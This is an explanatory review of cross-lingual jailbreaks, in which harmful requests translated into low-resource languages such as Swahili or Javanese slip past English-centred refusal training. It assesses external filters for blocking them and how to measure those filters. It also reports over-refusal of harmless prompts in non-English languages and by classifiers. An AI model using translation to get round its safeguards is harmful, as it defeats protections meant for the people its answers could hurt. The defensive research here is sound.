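# Filtering cross-lingual jailbreak attempts without retraining, new data or language-specific tuning

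## Why a jailbreak in another language can get past safeguards

Companies that offer large language models as assistants train them to decline certain requests, such as instructions for making a weapon or help with a fraud. A jailbreak attempt is a prompt meant to get that help anyway. Many attempts rely on an elaborate disguise, such as a role-play in which the model has to stay in character. In a cross-lingual jailbreak attempt, someone makes a request in another language, such as Swahili or Bengali, that the model would refuse in English, and sometimes the model answers. The target model is the one that receives the attempt and that a defender wants to protect.

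Unlike a jailbreak attempt, a plain harmful request doesn't try to get around a refusal. Translation makes the two harder to tell apart. "How do I hot-wire a car?" is a plain request in English, but it becomes a jailbreak attempt when someone translates it into Javanese hoping for weaker safeguards. A Javanese speaker could send the model identical text with no such intent.

People also confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, which is an attack on an application built around a model. The developer writes trusted instructions, the application joins them to text from elsewhere (an e-mail, a web page, a user's message), and an attacker uses the added text to try to override the instructions. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term, has objected to treating the two as the same. By his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack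 is prompt injection only if it involves joining trusted and untrusted text, while a jailbreak targets the safety filters inside the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), instead separates direct prompting attacks from indirect prompt injection and lists prompt injection as a form of misuse. Several public test sets mix jailbreaks and prompt injection.

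Developers build the first safeguard into the model by training it to refuse harmful requests. Whoever deploys the model can add an external filter, or guardrail, which checks queries before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user, and either blocks them or lets them through. Monitoring after release adds another layer. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this layering defence-in-depth, and Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. An attack can still get through if all the layers share a weakness, and language is plausibly one such weakness.

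Many deployers cannot control the first slice. They rent a model over the internet, send it text and get text back. They have no access to its weights (the numbers set during training) or its internal states, which makes it a black-box model for them.

### Safety training in English

Researchers call a language high-resource if a lot of digital text exists in it, and low-resource if little does, as with Javanese and Twi. English is the most high-resource language. A model learns many languages from its initial training text, some better than others. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests using example answers and human ratings, most of which are in English. So a model may be able to answer a question in Swahili even though its training included hardly any examples of refusing one in Swahili.

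Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that a model may give a harmful answer to a request it had refused once the request is translated, especially into a lower-resource language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) still treats safety transfer from English as unreliable. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and attributes the failures to thin coverage of some languages in the first stage of training, too few ratings from native speakers, and poor transfer between languages of what the model has learned internally about harm. The review adds that developers often test with translated English prompts, which miss harms rooted in a local culture. Safety training seems to transfer better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish, than between unrelated ones, according to *Multilingual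 Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026). In the same experiments, English-only training did not make models safe in other languages, even when the categories of harm were identical.

Many models do not follow the pattern that all this suggests, in which a model is less safe in languages with fewer resources.

### Sixty-one configurations in ten languages

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of unsafe prompts that draw a harmful answer from the target model. A high rate in Swahili may arise because the model's safeguards are weak in every language, because Swahili is hard for all models, or because a particular prompt changed meaning in translation. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues separate these causes using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability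 and questions' difficulty together, based on which questions each pupil got right. Here the pupil is a language model, the question is a prompt, and the right answer is a safe refusal.

The prompts came from MultiJail, a set of 315 English requests with translations into nine languages: Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The team tested 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) at up to four randomness settings each, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times, producing about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. Two human evaluators checked 300 of its verdicts and agreed with them on safe or unsafe in 93 and 97 percent of cases.

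The fitted equation gives the probability that a model responds safely to a given prompt in a given language:

P(safe) = σ( α · [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Four of the quantities carry the argument:

- θ is the model's general robustness, whatever the language.
- β is the hardness of the prompt itself, with English as the baseline.
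- γ is the difficulty that a language adds to every prompt.
- τ is the remainder: how much harder this one prompt is in this one language than the other terms predict.

Of the other two, δ shifts a model's robustness up or down in a particular language, and α reflects how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, γ, δ and τ are zero by definition. In an example with invented numbers, a model with θ = 2 refuses an English prompt with β = 0 and α = 1 about 88 percent of the time. If the Bengali version has τ = 3 and nothing else changes, the refusal rate drops to about 27 percent.

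Without constraints, changes in γ and τ could offset each other, since "Bengali is hard" and "all these prompts are hard in Bengali" describe the same data. The team therefore picked the 40 prompts that behave most alike across languages, held their τ close to zero, and shrank the other τ values toward zero unless the data supported larger ones. When one language was left out of the fitting, the equation still ranked a safe response above an unsafe one 87.5 percent of the time on average, while predictions from per-language averages did no better than chance.

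Models refused most of the prompts, and the attack success rate ranged from 2.3 to 28.1 percent across configurations. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as the simple rule predicts. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Across all its configurations, Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0 percent of prompts in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. In the eight configurations without a reasoning step, the rates were 35.4 and 18.8 percent.

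Failure to understand the prompts does not fully explain why Grok's rates were lower in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali than in English. Zhang and colleagues found that incomprehension accounted for 2.2 percent of Grok's responses in the audit, and after they corrected for it, the English rate was still at least six points higher than the other three. They also argue that the prompts having been written in English cannot explain why one model family is more vulnerable in English and another in other languages, because every model got the same prompts.

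That answer is good but not conclusive. On a second test set, XSafety, which was built using Google Translate, 22 of 53 configurations again failed most in English, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight from Grok. So the reversal is not limited to one dataset, but which models show it seems to depend partly on the prompts. Nobody has yet explained why the reversal happens.

Low-resource languages did fare worse in other respects. After allowing for a language's overall difficulty, 44 percent of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34 percent were harder in Swahili, compared with 17 to 27 percent in the other seven languages, which include Bengali, also low-resource. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often refusing a prompt on one try and answering it on the next, so a single refusal in Javanese is weaker evidence of safety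 than one in English.

Translation quality explains only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, but mistranslation matters a lot in the most extreme cases. The five largest gaps in the dataset all belong to one prompt, about hot-wiring a car, and its Bengali version asks how to warm a car up. The Chinese version of a question about drugging someone's drink asks about secretly drinking it. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably flawed. Presumably some of the "harmful" answers to such prompts are innocent replies to innocent questions, in which case the benchmark counts translation errors as safeguard failures.

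Some gaps remain even when the translation is good. Native speakers judged that 12 of 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ involved something culturally foreign or no longer seemed threatening in the new setting. One example is a request for someone's US Social Security number. The sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues suggest culture only as a plausible contributor.

The study covers only closed models, mostly the small, cheap versions in each family, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Its 61 configurations are not all independent, but the share that fails most in English is almost the same when the team counts only the base models (6 of 16). For anyone choosing a filter, the practical lesson is to test the target model in each language, including English, because a language's resource level is a poor substitute for that test.

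### Inside small open models

Refusal rates show where a model fails, but not why. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They used Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, which are open models whose internal states anyone can inspect. Each has 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

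As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. In English, harmful and harmless prompts land in separable regions. Subtracting the average harmless point from the average harmful one gives a direction, and earlier research has tied that direction to refusal. Oppong and colleagues did the same subtraction in each African language and computed how much of the English direction survives:

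retained share = (r_English · r_target) / (r_English · r_English) × 100

Here r is the direction in each language, and the dot is the dot product of two vectors. A score of 100 would mean that the English signal carries over in full, and a score of 0 would mean that none of it does. A negative score would mean that harmful prompts move the model's state in the opposite direction.

Eleven of the twelve pairings of language and model scored below 10 percent, and several scored below zero. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27 percent; Swahili in Mistral scored about minus 7 percent. Rewriting the prompts in locally natural terms changed little at the layer the team compared. The models also gave standard refusal phrases an average probability of only about 1 percent. However, this measure misses refusals that use other words or the wrong language, and Qwen2.5 answered some Twi prompts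 in French.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models understand the harmful content but fail to connect it to refusal. The evidence that the models understand it is mixed. The main example is a Mistral reply in Swahili that complies with a request to find a buyer for stolen goods. The team takes this as proof of understanding, but the annotation beside it records only "limited understanding" of the Swahili. The harmless text also came from different kinds of sources: a prompt-safety dataset for English, a general collection of parallel sentences for Twi, and general instruction data for the other languages. Some of the distance between the English and African directions may therefore reflect the kind of text, which could make the retained shares too low. The team stresses that its evidence is correlational, that models of this size get no explicit safety training in African languages,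 and that the models break Amharic into fragments that may distort the measurements.

Even if these results are heavily discounted, it would be rash to assume that English refusal training carries over to Twi or Hausa in models like these. The Swahili results also fit Zhang and colleagues' finding, in much larger commercial systems, that the outcome depends on the combination of model and language. A deployer therefore cannot predict it from the language alone.

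A company that rents a black-box model cannot retrain it or look inside it, so it can only add an external filter. That filter may have the same weakness as the model, because it is also built mostly from English material. For example, a filter that compares each incoming query with a stored list of known English attacks works only if the software treats a Swahili query and its English counterpart as similar. The question is whether any external filter can close the gap between languages without retraining a model, collecting new data or tuning anything for a particular language.

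## Which kinds of filter the three conditions allow

The three conditions come from *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a defender can stop cross-lingual jailbreak attempts "without retraining, additional data collection, or language-specific tuning". The paper's filter compares each incoming query with a codebook, a fixed list of known English attack prompts. To do this, it turns the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter blocks the query if its embedding is close enough to that of any prompt in the codebook.

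Alanova and colleagues set the three conditions for a practical reason. Fine-tuning a model on multilingual jailbreak data can lower attack success a lot, but it requires access to the model, prepared data and work on particular languages, and many deployers lack at least one of these. Alanova and colleagues do not define the conditions precisely, though, and which filters qualify depends on the definitions.

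### Outside the target model or inside it

An external filter does not alter the target model, whereas fine-tuning changes its weights. Steering keeps the weights the same but shifts the model's internal states in a safer direction while it writes an answer. Someone who rents the model can't use either fine-tuning or steering.

*One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 18 earlier defences by whether they work independently of the protected model and whether they focus on multilingual use. Five are independent and four are multilingual, but none is both. The comparison understates the existing work because it leaves out two multilingual guards, MrGuard and PromptGuard, that the paper itself describes.

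A defence that doesn't depend on the target's internals isn't necessarily a filter, either. SelfReminder, one of the five, adds a safety instruction to the prompt, which a deployer can do with a rented model and without training or data. But the target still has to refuse harmful requests itself, using whatever safeguards it has in the user's language, so the reminder may fail where those safeguards do.

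### No retraining

On a loose reading, only the target's weights have to stay fixed, and the deployer may train a separate detector to place in front of it. On a strict reading, the deployer trains nothing. Alanova and colleagues are very unlikely to have meant to ban every component that anybody has trained, because that would exclude the codebook filter, which needs a trained embedding model. Such a ban would leave little more than keyword lists and hand-written patterns.

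Even the strict reading leaves some cases unclear, because people disagree about what counts as training. *Do LLMs Understand the Safety of Their Inputs?* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) presented a "training-free" method that classifies a prompt by its distance from safe and unsafe examples in a model's internal states. A later version of the paper, *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (published at a 2026 machine-learning conference), instead describes the method as using "lightweight training". The method had changed, and now learns how much weight to give each layer of the model. But the later version also counts calculating the average safe and unsafe points as training, and any method based on distances to such averages needs that step, even if it is called training-free.

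A filter can reasonably be said to avoid retraining if the deployer doesn't have to run an optimisation that adjusts a model's parameters. A filter that stores and averages examples would meet this condition, but one that learns weights for layers would not. The distinction is a little arbitrary, since both need labelled examples and can run on an ordinary computer.

### No new data

Under the loose reading of "no new data", the deployer may download existing data, including public lists of attacks and labelled prompts for choosing a threshold (the score at or above which the filter blocks a query), but may not write, collect or label anything new. Under the strict reading, the deployer may not build the filter from any labelled examples, whatever their source.

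Several methods that need no training still need examples. kNNGuard (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) compares an ordinary language model's internal representation of a query with its representations of stored safe and unsafe prompts. Moving it to a new domain requires a new set of labelled prompts but no training. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) used 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples per task, taking those for harmful content from a public training set.

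A hundred public examples are easy to gather, but they have to suit the texts being filtered. Ronchetti found that a bank of short prompts worked poorly on texts of more than 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and that adding a second bank of longer prompts helped. He didn't vary the language, but his result is a reason to check whether a bank of English prompts works for Swahili queries before assuming that no one needs to collect Swahili prompts.

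Under the strict reading, a deployer also has no labelled prompts and so cannot choose a threshold on evidence or measure how often the filter is wrong. Some filters return only "safe" or "unsafe" and need no threshold, but they still need testing. It makes more sense to apply the condition to building the filter but not to testing it.

### No language-specific tuning

Both readings rule out a separate threshold for each language, because the deployer would have to identify the language of every query and have labelled prompts, or at least machine-translated ones, in each language.

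In their main test, Alanova and colleagues broke the condition against language-specific tuning by picking a separate threshold for each language and translation system. They set each threshold so that the filter blocked no more than 1 percent of harmless prompts, then measured the share of unsafe prompts it caught. On the first of their four test sets, the thresholds ranged from 0.73 for one set of Arabic translations to 0.79 for English.

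They also propose a single threshold of 0.66 for every language, which would satisfy the condition. On that first test set, however, this threshold would block at least 28.4 percent of harmless English prompts, far above the 1 percent limit, because the filter already blocks that many at 0.725 and lowering the threshold cannot reduce the number. The catch rates the team reports for the 1 percent limit therefore do not apply to a filter with one threshold for all languages.

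It is harder to say whether the conditions allow a deployer to translate every query into English and check the result with an English filter. The loose reading allows this, because the deployer installs one general translation system and adjusts nothing for any language. The strict reading rules it out, because the system exists only to handle differences between languages and its developers trained it on text in each one. Alanova and colleagues list translation and "language-specific adaptation" separately among the things their filter does without, which suggests that they consider the two different.

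### Where the training went

The codebook filter is called "training-free", but building it relied on thousands of labelled prompts and two models that had already been trained. Alanova and colleagues started with 15,237 English prompts labelled unsafe in a public dataset. They removed duplicates, very short prompts and malformed ones, then ran the rest through two guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They kept the 13,811 prompts that at least one guard model labelled unsafe. They set aside other labelled prompts from the same dataset to choose the threshold.

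The deployer trains nothing, but the filter relies on three trained models and thousands of labels. The two guards are needed only to clean the list. The embedding model, BGE-M3, processes every query, and the filter can match a Russian prompt with an English one only because BGE-M3's developers trained it on multiple languages.

A deployer who can run Qwen3Guard, one of the two guards, to clean a list could also run it on incoming queries. Since the codebook still depends on trained safety models, it is only worth using if it is faster, cheaper or more accurate than a guard.

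Other methods with the same label also depend on earlier training. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes a "training-free" way to check an answer while the model is still writing it. The method starts with a guard already trained to judge finished text and uses safe and unsafe samples from public benchmarks to find the guard's most useful internal signals.

The developers of a ready-made guard have done nearly all the work before anyone deploys it. According to *CREST* (2025), which presents a competing guard, PolyGuard's developers trained it on 1.91 million samples in 17 languages. Anyone who downloads PolyGuard benefits from that training without retraining a model or collecting prompts.

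The three conditions are meant to spare deployers work that they cannot do, so a filter should be judged by how much work it leaves to the deployer. By that measure, a guard trained on nearly two million samples meets the conditions more fully than a codebook of 13,811 prompts.

### Sorting the candidates

Given that purpose, the most sensible standard is strict about training but loose about new data and language-specific tuning. The deployer trains nothing, may download public data and a general translation system, and uses the same settings for every language. The verdicts below apply this standard to a deployer with only black-box access to the target model. The three middle columns show the result under the loose reading, then a slash, then the result under the strict reading.

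| Approach | No retraining | No new data | No language-specific tuning | Access needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning of the target | broken / broken | met with public data / broken | met / broken | Target's weights | Excluded |
| Steering the target's internal states | met / met | met / broken | met / met | Target's internal states | Excluded by access |
| Codebook matching | met / met | met / broken | met / met, with one threshold | Text | Allowed |
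| Translate-then-classify | met / met | met / met, with a ready-made classifier | met / broken | Text | Allowed |
| Ready-made guard model | met / met | met / met | met / met | Text | Allowed |
| Prompted judge | met / met | met / met | met / met | Text | Allowed |
| Reading a helper model's states | met / met, if no weights are learned | met / broken | met / met | Text, plus the states of an open helper | Allowed with suitable hardware |
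| Training one's own multilingual detector | met / broken | broken / broken | met / broken | Text | Excluded |

A prompted judge is a general language model that the deployer instructs to assess whether a text is unsafe. It easily meets the three conditions because the deployer does not have to supply examples or train it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that simple prompting let models recognise harmful inputs that they would otherwise have mishandled, so a judge need not be stronger than the target model. But meeting the conditions does not show that a prompted judge works in Amharic.

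Whether the conditions allow a filter that reads a model's internal states depends on which model the states come from. The deployer cannot read the target's states, but can send a copy of each query to a small open model and read that model's states instead. Ronchetti used open models of about 4 billion parameters. The filter is then fully external, but the deployer has to run the helper model, and a firm that only rents models may not have the hardware.

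Training a detector doesn't meet the conditions, even though it leaves the target model unchanged. Jiang and colleagues built theirs from 2,232 harmless and 1,239 jailbreak samples in 11 languages. They had a language model translate English prompts and discarded translations that changed the meaning or no longer served the original purpose. Even if the translations count as old data in new languages, someone has to produce and check them and then train the detector on them, and the conditions were meant to spare deployers that work.

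If Jiang and colleagues' detector were available for download, however, another firm could install it as a ready-made guard and meet all three conditions. Whether the same software meets the conditions therefore depends on who trained it.

The filter in *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) does not fit neatly into any of the rows. It learns only what harmless prompts look like and flags anything unusual. The team passed about 40,000 harmless English prompts from public collections through three embedding models and fitted a statistical model to the results, using no attack examples and no calibration for particular languages. The filter comes close to meeting the conditions, but the deployer has to fit the statistical model, which fails the strict reading of "no retraining". It would meet that reading if its developers supplied the model already fitted.

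Its multilingual results need more caution. On one test set, the filter scored an AUC of about 0.98 in each of 14 languages. AUC is the probability that a random unsafe text scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.98 is nearly perfect. But the harmless texts in every comparison came from the team's own safe collection, which they describe as English. If the unsafe texts are in Turkish, for example, a filter could do well by rating all Turkish text as unsafe.

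The English score is about the same as the others, which is some evidence against this explanation. If a foreign language alone made a text look unusual, scores should be higher outside English. But this doesn't settle the question. Ganguly and colleagues did not measure how often the filter blocks harmless Turkish text, which a deployer with Turkish customers needs to know.

### Who is bound by the conditions

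A small firm might run its customer-service assistant on a rented model and serve customers who write in Swahili and Amharic. It might have no labelled attacks in either language and no one on staff who could write or check them. Jiang and colleagues assume a similar defender, who sees only the queries and has limited computing resources, but they also assume that this defender can train a detector. The small firm can't, so all three conditions apply to it.

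If the firm may not pass customers' messages to another company, it cannot use an online translation service or a judge model hosted by another company. It would have to run a translation system, a guard model or an embedding model on its own machines. The three conditions don't cover confidentiality or running costs, but either could rule out a filter that the table lists as allowed.

A company that hosts an open model itself can fine-tune it, so it should not accept the three conditions by default. Recent results suggest that multilingual safety training carries over to languages outside the training data. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports such transfer to 16 held-out languages after training in 43. *ACTR* (2026) trains reasoning models to keep their answers consistent with their safety reasoning. After this training, Qwen3-8B's attack success rate in Swahili fell from 62.9 to 1.3 percent,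 although the training data contained no Swahili.

Across the four held-out languages in that experiment, Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 23.5 to 1.3 percent, but Gemma4-12B's fell only from 9.4 to 5.6 percent. Even so, a company that can retrain its model should try this before relying on a filter alone.

A firm with capable engineers and a rented target model falls between these two cases. It cannot fine-tune the target, but it could machine-translate public English attacks and train a detector as Jiang and colleagues did. Its only hard limit is the lack of access. The bans on training and new data are choices about cost, and the firm should drop them if the filters that meet them let too many attacks through.

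## What a filter must achieve to count as working

A filter can fail by letting an attack through or by blocking a harmless query. It can easily avoid the first error by blocking everything, or the second by blocking nothing, so a claim about a filter is useful only if it gives both error rates at the same setting, for each language the deployer serves.

### Two rates and one threshold

Most filters give each query a score and block those that reach the deployer's chosen threshold. To see how well this works, a tester runs the filter on prompts that already have a label, unsafe or harmless, and computes two rates:

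catch rate = unsafe prompts blocked / all unsafe prompts

false-positive rate = harmless prompts blocked / all harmless prompts

Papers also call the catch rate the true positive rate or recall. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, instead reports the pass-guardrail rate, which is the share of attacks that get past the filter. A catch rate of 85 percent is a pass-guardrail rate of 15 percent.

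Lowering the threshold can only raise the two rates or leave them unchanged. Researchers often sum up all possible thresholds in one number, the AUC. Written out in full, with ties counting half, it is:

AUC = P(unsafe score > harmless score) + ½ · P(unsafe score = harmless score)

The AUC is 0.5 for a filter that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. It equals the average catch rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100 percent. Most of that range is useless to a deployer, who cannot block 40 percent of harmless queries and may not be able to tolerate blocking more than 1 percent.

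Two filters with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at a low false-positive rate. Hypothetical filter A scores 5 percent of harmless prompts, perhaps those that mention drugs or weapons, above every attack, and the other 95 percent below every attack. Its AUC is 0.95, but a threshold that blocks only 1 percent of harmless prompts has to lie above every attack, so the filter catches nothing. Hypothetical filter B scores 90 percent of attacks above every harmless prompt and does no better than chance on the rest. Its AUC is also 0.95, but it catches at least 90 percent of attacks at the same false-positive rate. Real filters usually fall between these two. If the scores of unsafe and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a filter with an AUC of 0.95 catches 50 percent of attacks at a 1 percent false-positive rate and 22 percent at 0.1 percent.

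A high AUC can also mislead when a filter handles several languages. Suppose English attacks score around 0.8 and harmless English prompts around 0.5, while Swahili attacks score around 0.6 and harmless Swahili prompts around 0.3. The filter separates attacks from harmless prompts almost perfectly within each language, but a threshold of 0.7 stops the English attacks and lets the Swahili ones through.

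Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found a shift of this kind in three small open models. They computed a harmfulness score from the models' internal states in 23 languages. Its AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the models seldom refused harmful requests. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so a threshold chosen on high-resource languages could be badly placed for the others. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the new language often helped. A deployer who isn't allowed to tune for individual languages can't do this, and needs a filter whose scores are already comparable across languages.

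### When attacks are rare

Public test sets often contain about as many unsafe prompts as harmless ones, but ordinary traffic probably has a much smaller share of unsafe prompts. If a service receives 1,000,000 queries, of which 1,000 are attacks, a filter with a false-positive rate of 1 percent blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless queries, however good it is at catching attacks.

| Catch rate | False-positive rate | Attacks blocked | Harmless queries blocked | Attacks as a share of everything blocked |
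|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1% | 850 | 9,990 | 7.8% |
| 5% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 85% | 0.1% | 850 | 999 | 46.0% |

The filter blocks about 12 harmless queries for every attack it blocks if it catches 85 percent of attacks, and about 200 if it catches 5 percent. Even if it caught every attack, most of the queries it blocked would be harmless, and only reducing false positives would change that.

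In general, if a share π of all queries are attacks, the filter's catch rate is c and its false-positive rate is f, then

share of blocked queries that are attacks = π·c / (π·c + (1 − π)·f)

The effect is well known outside AI. *Censorship Resistance* (2014), on how censors filter internet traffic, notes that when the false-positive rate equals or exceeds the share of traffic a censor is looking for, almost everything the censor blocks may be a false positive.

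On a test set that is half attacks, 98.8 percent of the prompts blocked by the filter in the table's top row would be attacks. That high figure depends on the test set's even mix, so the catch rate and the false-positive rate are more useful to publish. A deployer can combine them with its own estimate of π, which may differ by language. If attackers favour Zulu because the safeguards are weak in it, and few customers write in it, attacks will make up a larger share of the Zulu queries.

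The service's response to a blocked query should depend on what share of blocked queries are attacks. A polite refusal delays an innocent customer slightly, but suspending an account after one blocked query would be indefensible if only 7.8 percent of blocked queries were attacks.

### The rate depends on who is asking

A filter's false-positive rate depends on the harmless text it receives, so the same filter could wrongly flag far more requests for a chemistry publisher than for a shoe shop. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that filters Anthropic built against jailbreaks made the system much more robust without refusing a significant amount of user traffic. But the filters wrongly flagged 1.50 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05 percent of those in GPQA, a harder set written by specialists. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes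 at the same level of robustness.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows a similar dependence for two text-only guards. When the harmless prompts were ordinary, the guards' block rates were 87 and 80 points higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. When the harmless prompts were chosen to be difficult, these gaps shrank to 22 and 71 points. The difficulty of the harmless prompts can therefore change which guard looks better, as well as how good each one looks.

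A rate measured in English does not carry over to other languages either. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested models on unsafe prompts and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones. Qwen2.5-7B refused 6.4 percent of the harmless prompts in English and between 13.0 and 23.7 percent in the other 11 languages, while its refusals of unsafe prompts hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5 percent of the unsafe prompts in English but 69.5 percent in Turkish. The experiment measured refusals by models, not filters, but a general model serving as a judge could plausibly also flag more harmless prompts or miss more unsafe ones outside English.

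A deployer can put a rough ceiling on the false-positive rate in its own traffic without labelling any queries. Every blocked query is either an attack or a false positive, so false positives can't outnumber blocked queries. In the example above, the filter with an 85 percent catch rate blocks 10,840 of the 1,000,000 queries, or 1.08 percent, which is close to the true false-positive rate of 1 percent. The ceiling is useful only while attacks are rare, and it doesn't show how many attacks the filter misses.

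### Attacks that reach the model

Blocking attacks matters because some of them would have worked. The attack success rate counts those:

attack success rate = unsafe prompts that draw a harmful answer / all unsafe prompts sent

Wang and colleagues count an attack on a filtered system as successful only if the filter lets it through and the target model then gives a harmful answer. The system's attack success rate is therefore the share of attacks that pass the filter multiplied by the share of those that then get a harmful answer.

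Measuring the attack success rate only among prompts that pass a filter can make a helpful filter look dangerous. Suppose 100 of 500 attacks succeed against an unprotected model, a rate of 20 percent. A filter then lets 100 of the 500 through, and 40 of these succeed. Harmful answers fall by 60 percent, from 100 to 40, and the success rate across all 500 attacks falls to 8 percent. But the rate among the prompts that passed is 40 percent, twice the original rate, because the filter mostly blocked attacks that the model would have refused anyway (340 of 400).

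*BioFirewall* (2026) found a similar selection problem when testing language models as screeners for dangerous genetic sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4 percent of the toxin sequences but only 6.6 percent of the benign ones. The measured catch rate changed by an order of magnitude depending on whether the testers excluded such refusals or counted them as warnings.

A high catch rate doesn't guarantee less harm either. The filter in the example caught 80 percent of attacks and prevented 60 percent of the harmful answers. Another filter could also catch 400 of the 500 attacks but prevent no harmful answers, because the model would have refused all 400 anyway. A filter that misses the same attacks as the model could come close to this.

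Measuring attack success also requires deciding which answers are harmful, and the choice of scorer can matter more than every other difference. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 50 requests on three models, using eight kinds of attack. For attacks in low-resource languages, a keyword-based scorer counted 96.0 percent of the 150 cases as successes, a fine-tuned scorer counted 62.7 percent, and a third, labelled SR-Q, counted 2.7 percent. These attacks ranked first of the eight with two scorers and last with SR-Q. Of 50 answers checked from one model, Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help anyone do harm.

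The language in which a judge reads an answer can also affect its verdict. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared harm labels for 163 answers to Igbo requests before and after translation. The labels agreed in 72.4 percent of cases, and the share labelled harmful rose from 46.6 to 57.1 percent after translation. By contrast, the results of *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) held up when a judge read the answers in English translation. For *Command A* (2025), the developer Cohere used a small development set to decide for each language whether the judge should read the original or a translation.

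The catch rate avoids this difficulty because it requires labels only for the prompts, so it is better for comparing filters. The attack success rate is still needed to measure how much harm a filter prevents, but speakers of each language should check a sample of the verdicts.

### Measuring in 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The study is most useful here as a guide to measurement. To separate the effect of translation from weaknesses that already exist in English, it takes only the prompts that a model answered safely in English and counts how many draw an unsafe answer after translation. The mean rates ranged from 21.9 to 44.4 percent.

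A filter that catches 50 percent of attacks in English and 45 percent in Swahili may miss different attacks in each language, even though the rates are similar. The number of attacks it catches in English but misses in Swahili shows how many blocked attacks an attacker could get through by translating them.

This calculation can mislead when verdicts vary at random. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to any prompt 20 percent of the time, whatever the language. Of the prompts it answered safely in English, 20 percent would get a harmful answer in Swahili, even though translation had no effect. Running the English prompts again would reveal this, because 20 percent of those first answered safely would also get a harmful answer the second time. A prompted judge's verdicts can also vary, so a test of one needs this second English run.

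Broken translations are harder to deal with. Migone found that attacks succeeded more often in certain language families, and that the ten models broadly shared this pattern. However, the pattern was confounded with how often the translations had broken down, so it doesn't establish that those languages are inherently riskier. The differences between models remained after every control. In a filter test, letting through an attack that translation has turned into nonsense isn't a miss, because the text is no longer an attack.

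Poor understanding of a language can also make a model look safe. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 18 percent of the time in English and 41 percent in Yoruba. Attacks on Aya 101, however, had a success rate 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. The paper cautions against treating such a drop as a sign of safety without a further check.

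Migone's results also cast doubt on rankings. Nine of the ten models changed rank across three ways of conditioning, although all three estimate the same quantity from the same responses. Anyone comparing filters should choose the calculation before seeing the results and treat small differences as ties.

### Designing the test

The tester first chooses one threshold for all languages, using prompts that aren't in the test, and then keeps it fixed. Choosing the threshold after the test, or choosing a separate one for each language, would mean testing a filter that the deployer isn't allowed to run.

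An evaluation must report results separately for each language. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that check each action of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. They translated only the user's request and left the action and its label unchanged, so the correct verdict stayed the same. With requests in Amharic, the false-positive rate of one guard, Nemotron 3.5 30B, rose by 5.0 points. The catch rate of a smaller one, Nemotron Nano 9B, fell by 7.4 points. Testing only in English would have missed both problems, and averaging over guards or languages could have hidden them. As a control, the researchers also changed only the spacing of the English requests and counted how many verdicts flipped. A prompt filter has a somewhat different task, but the same control would work there and is easy to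 run.

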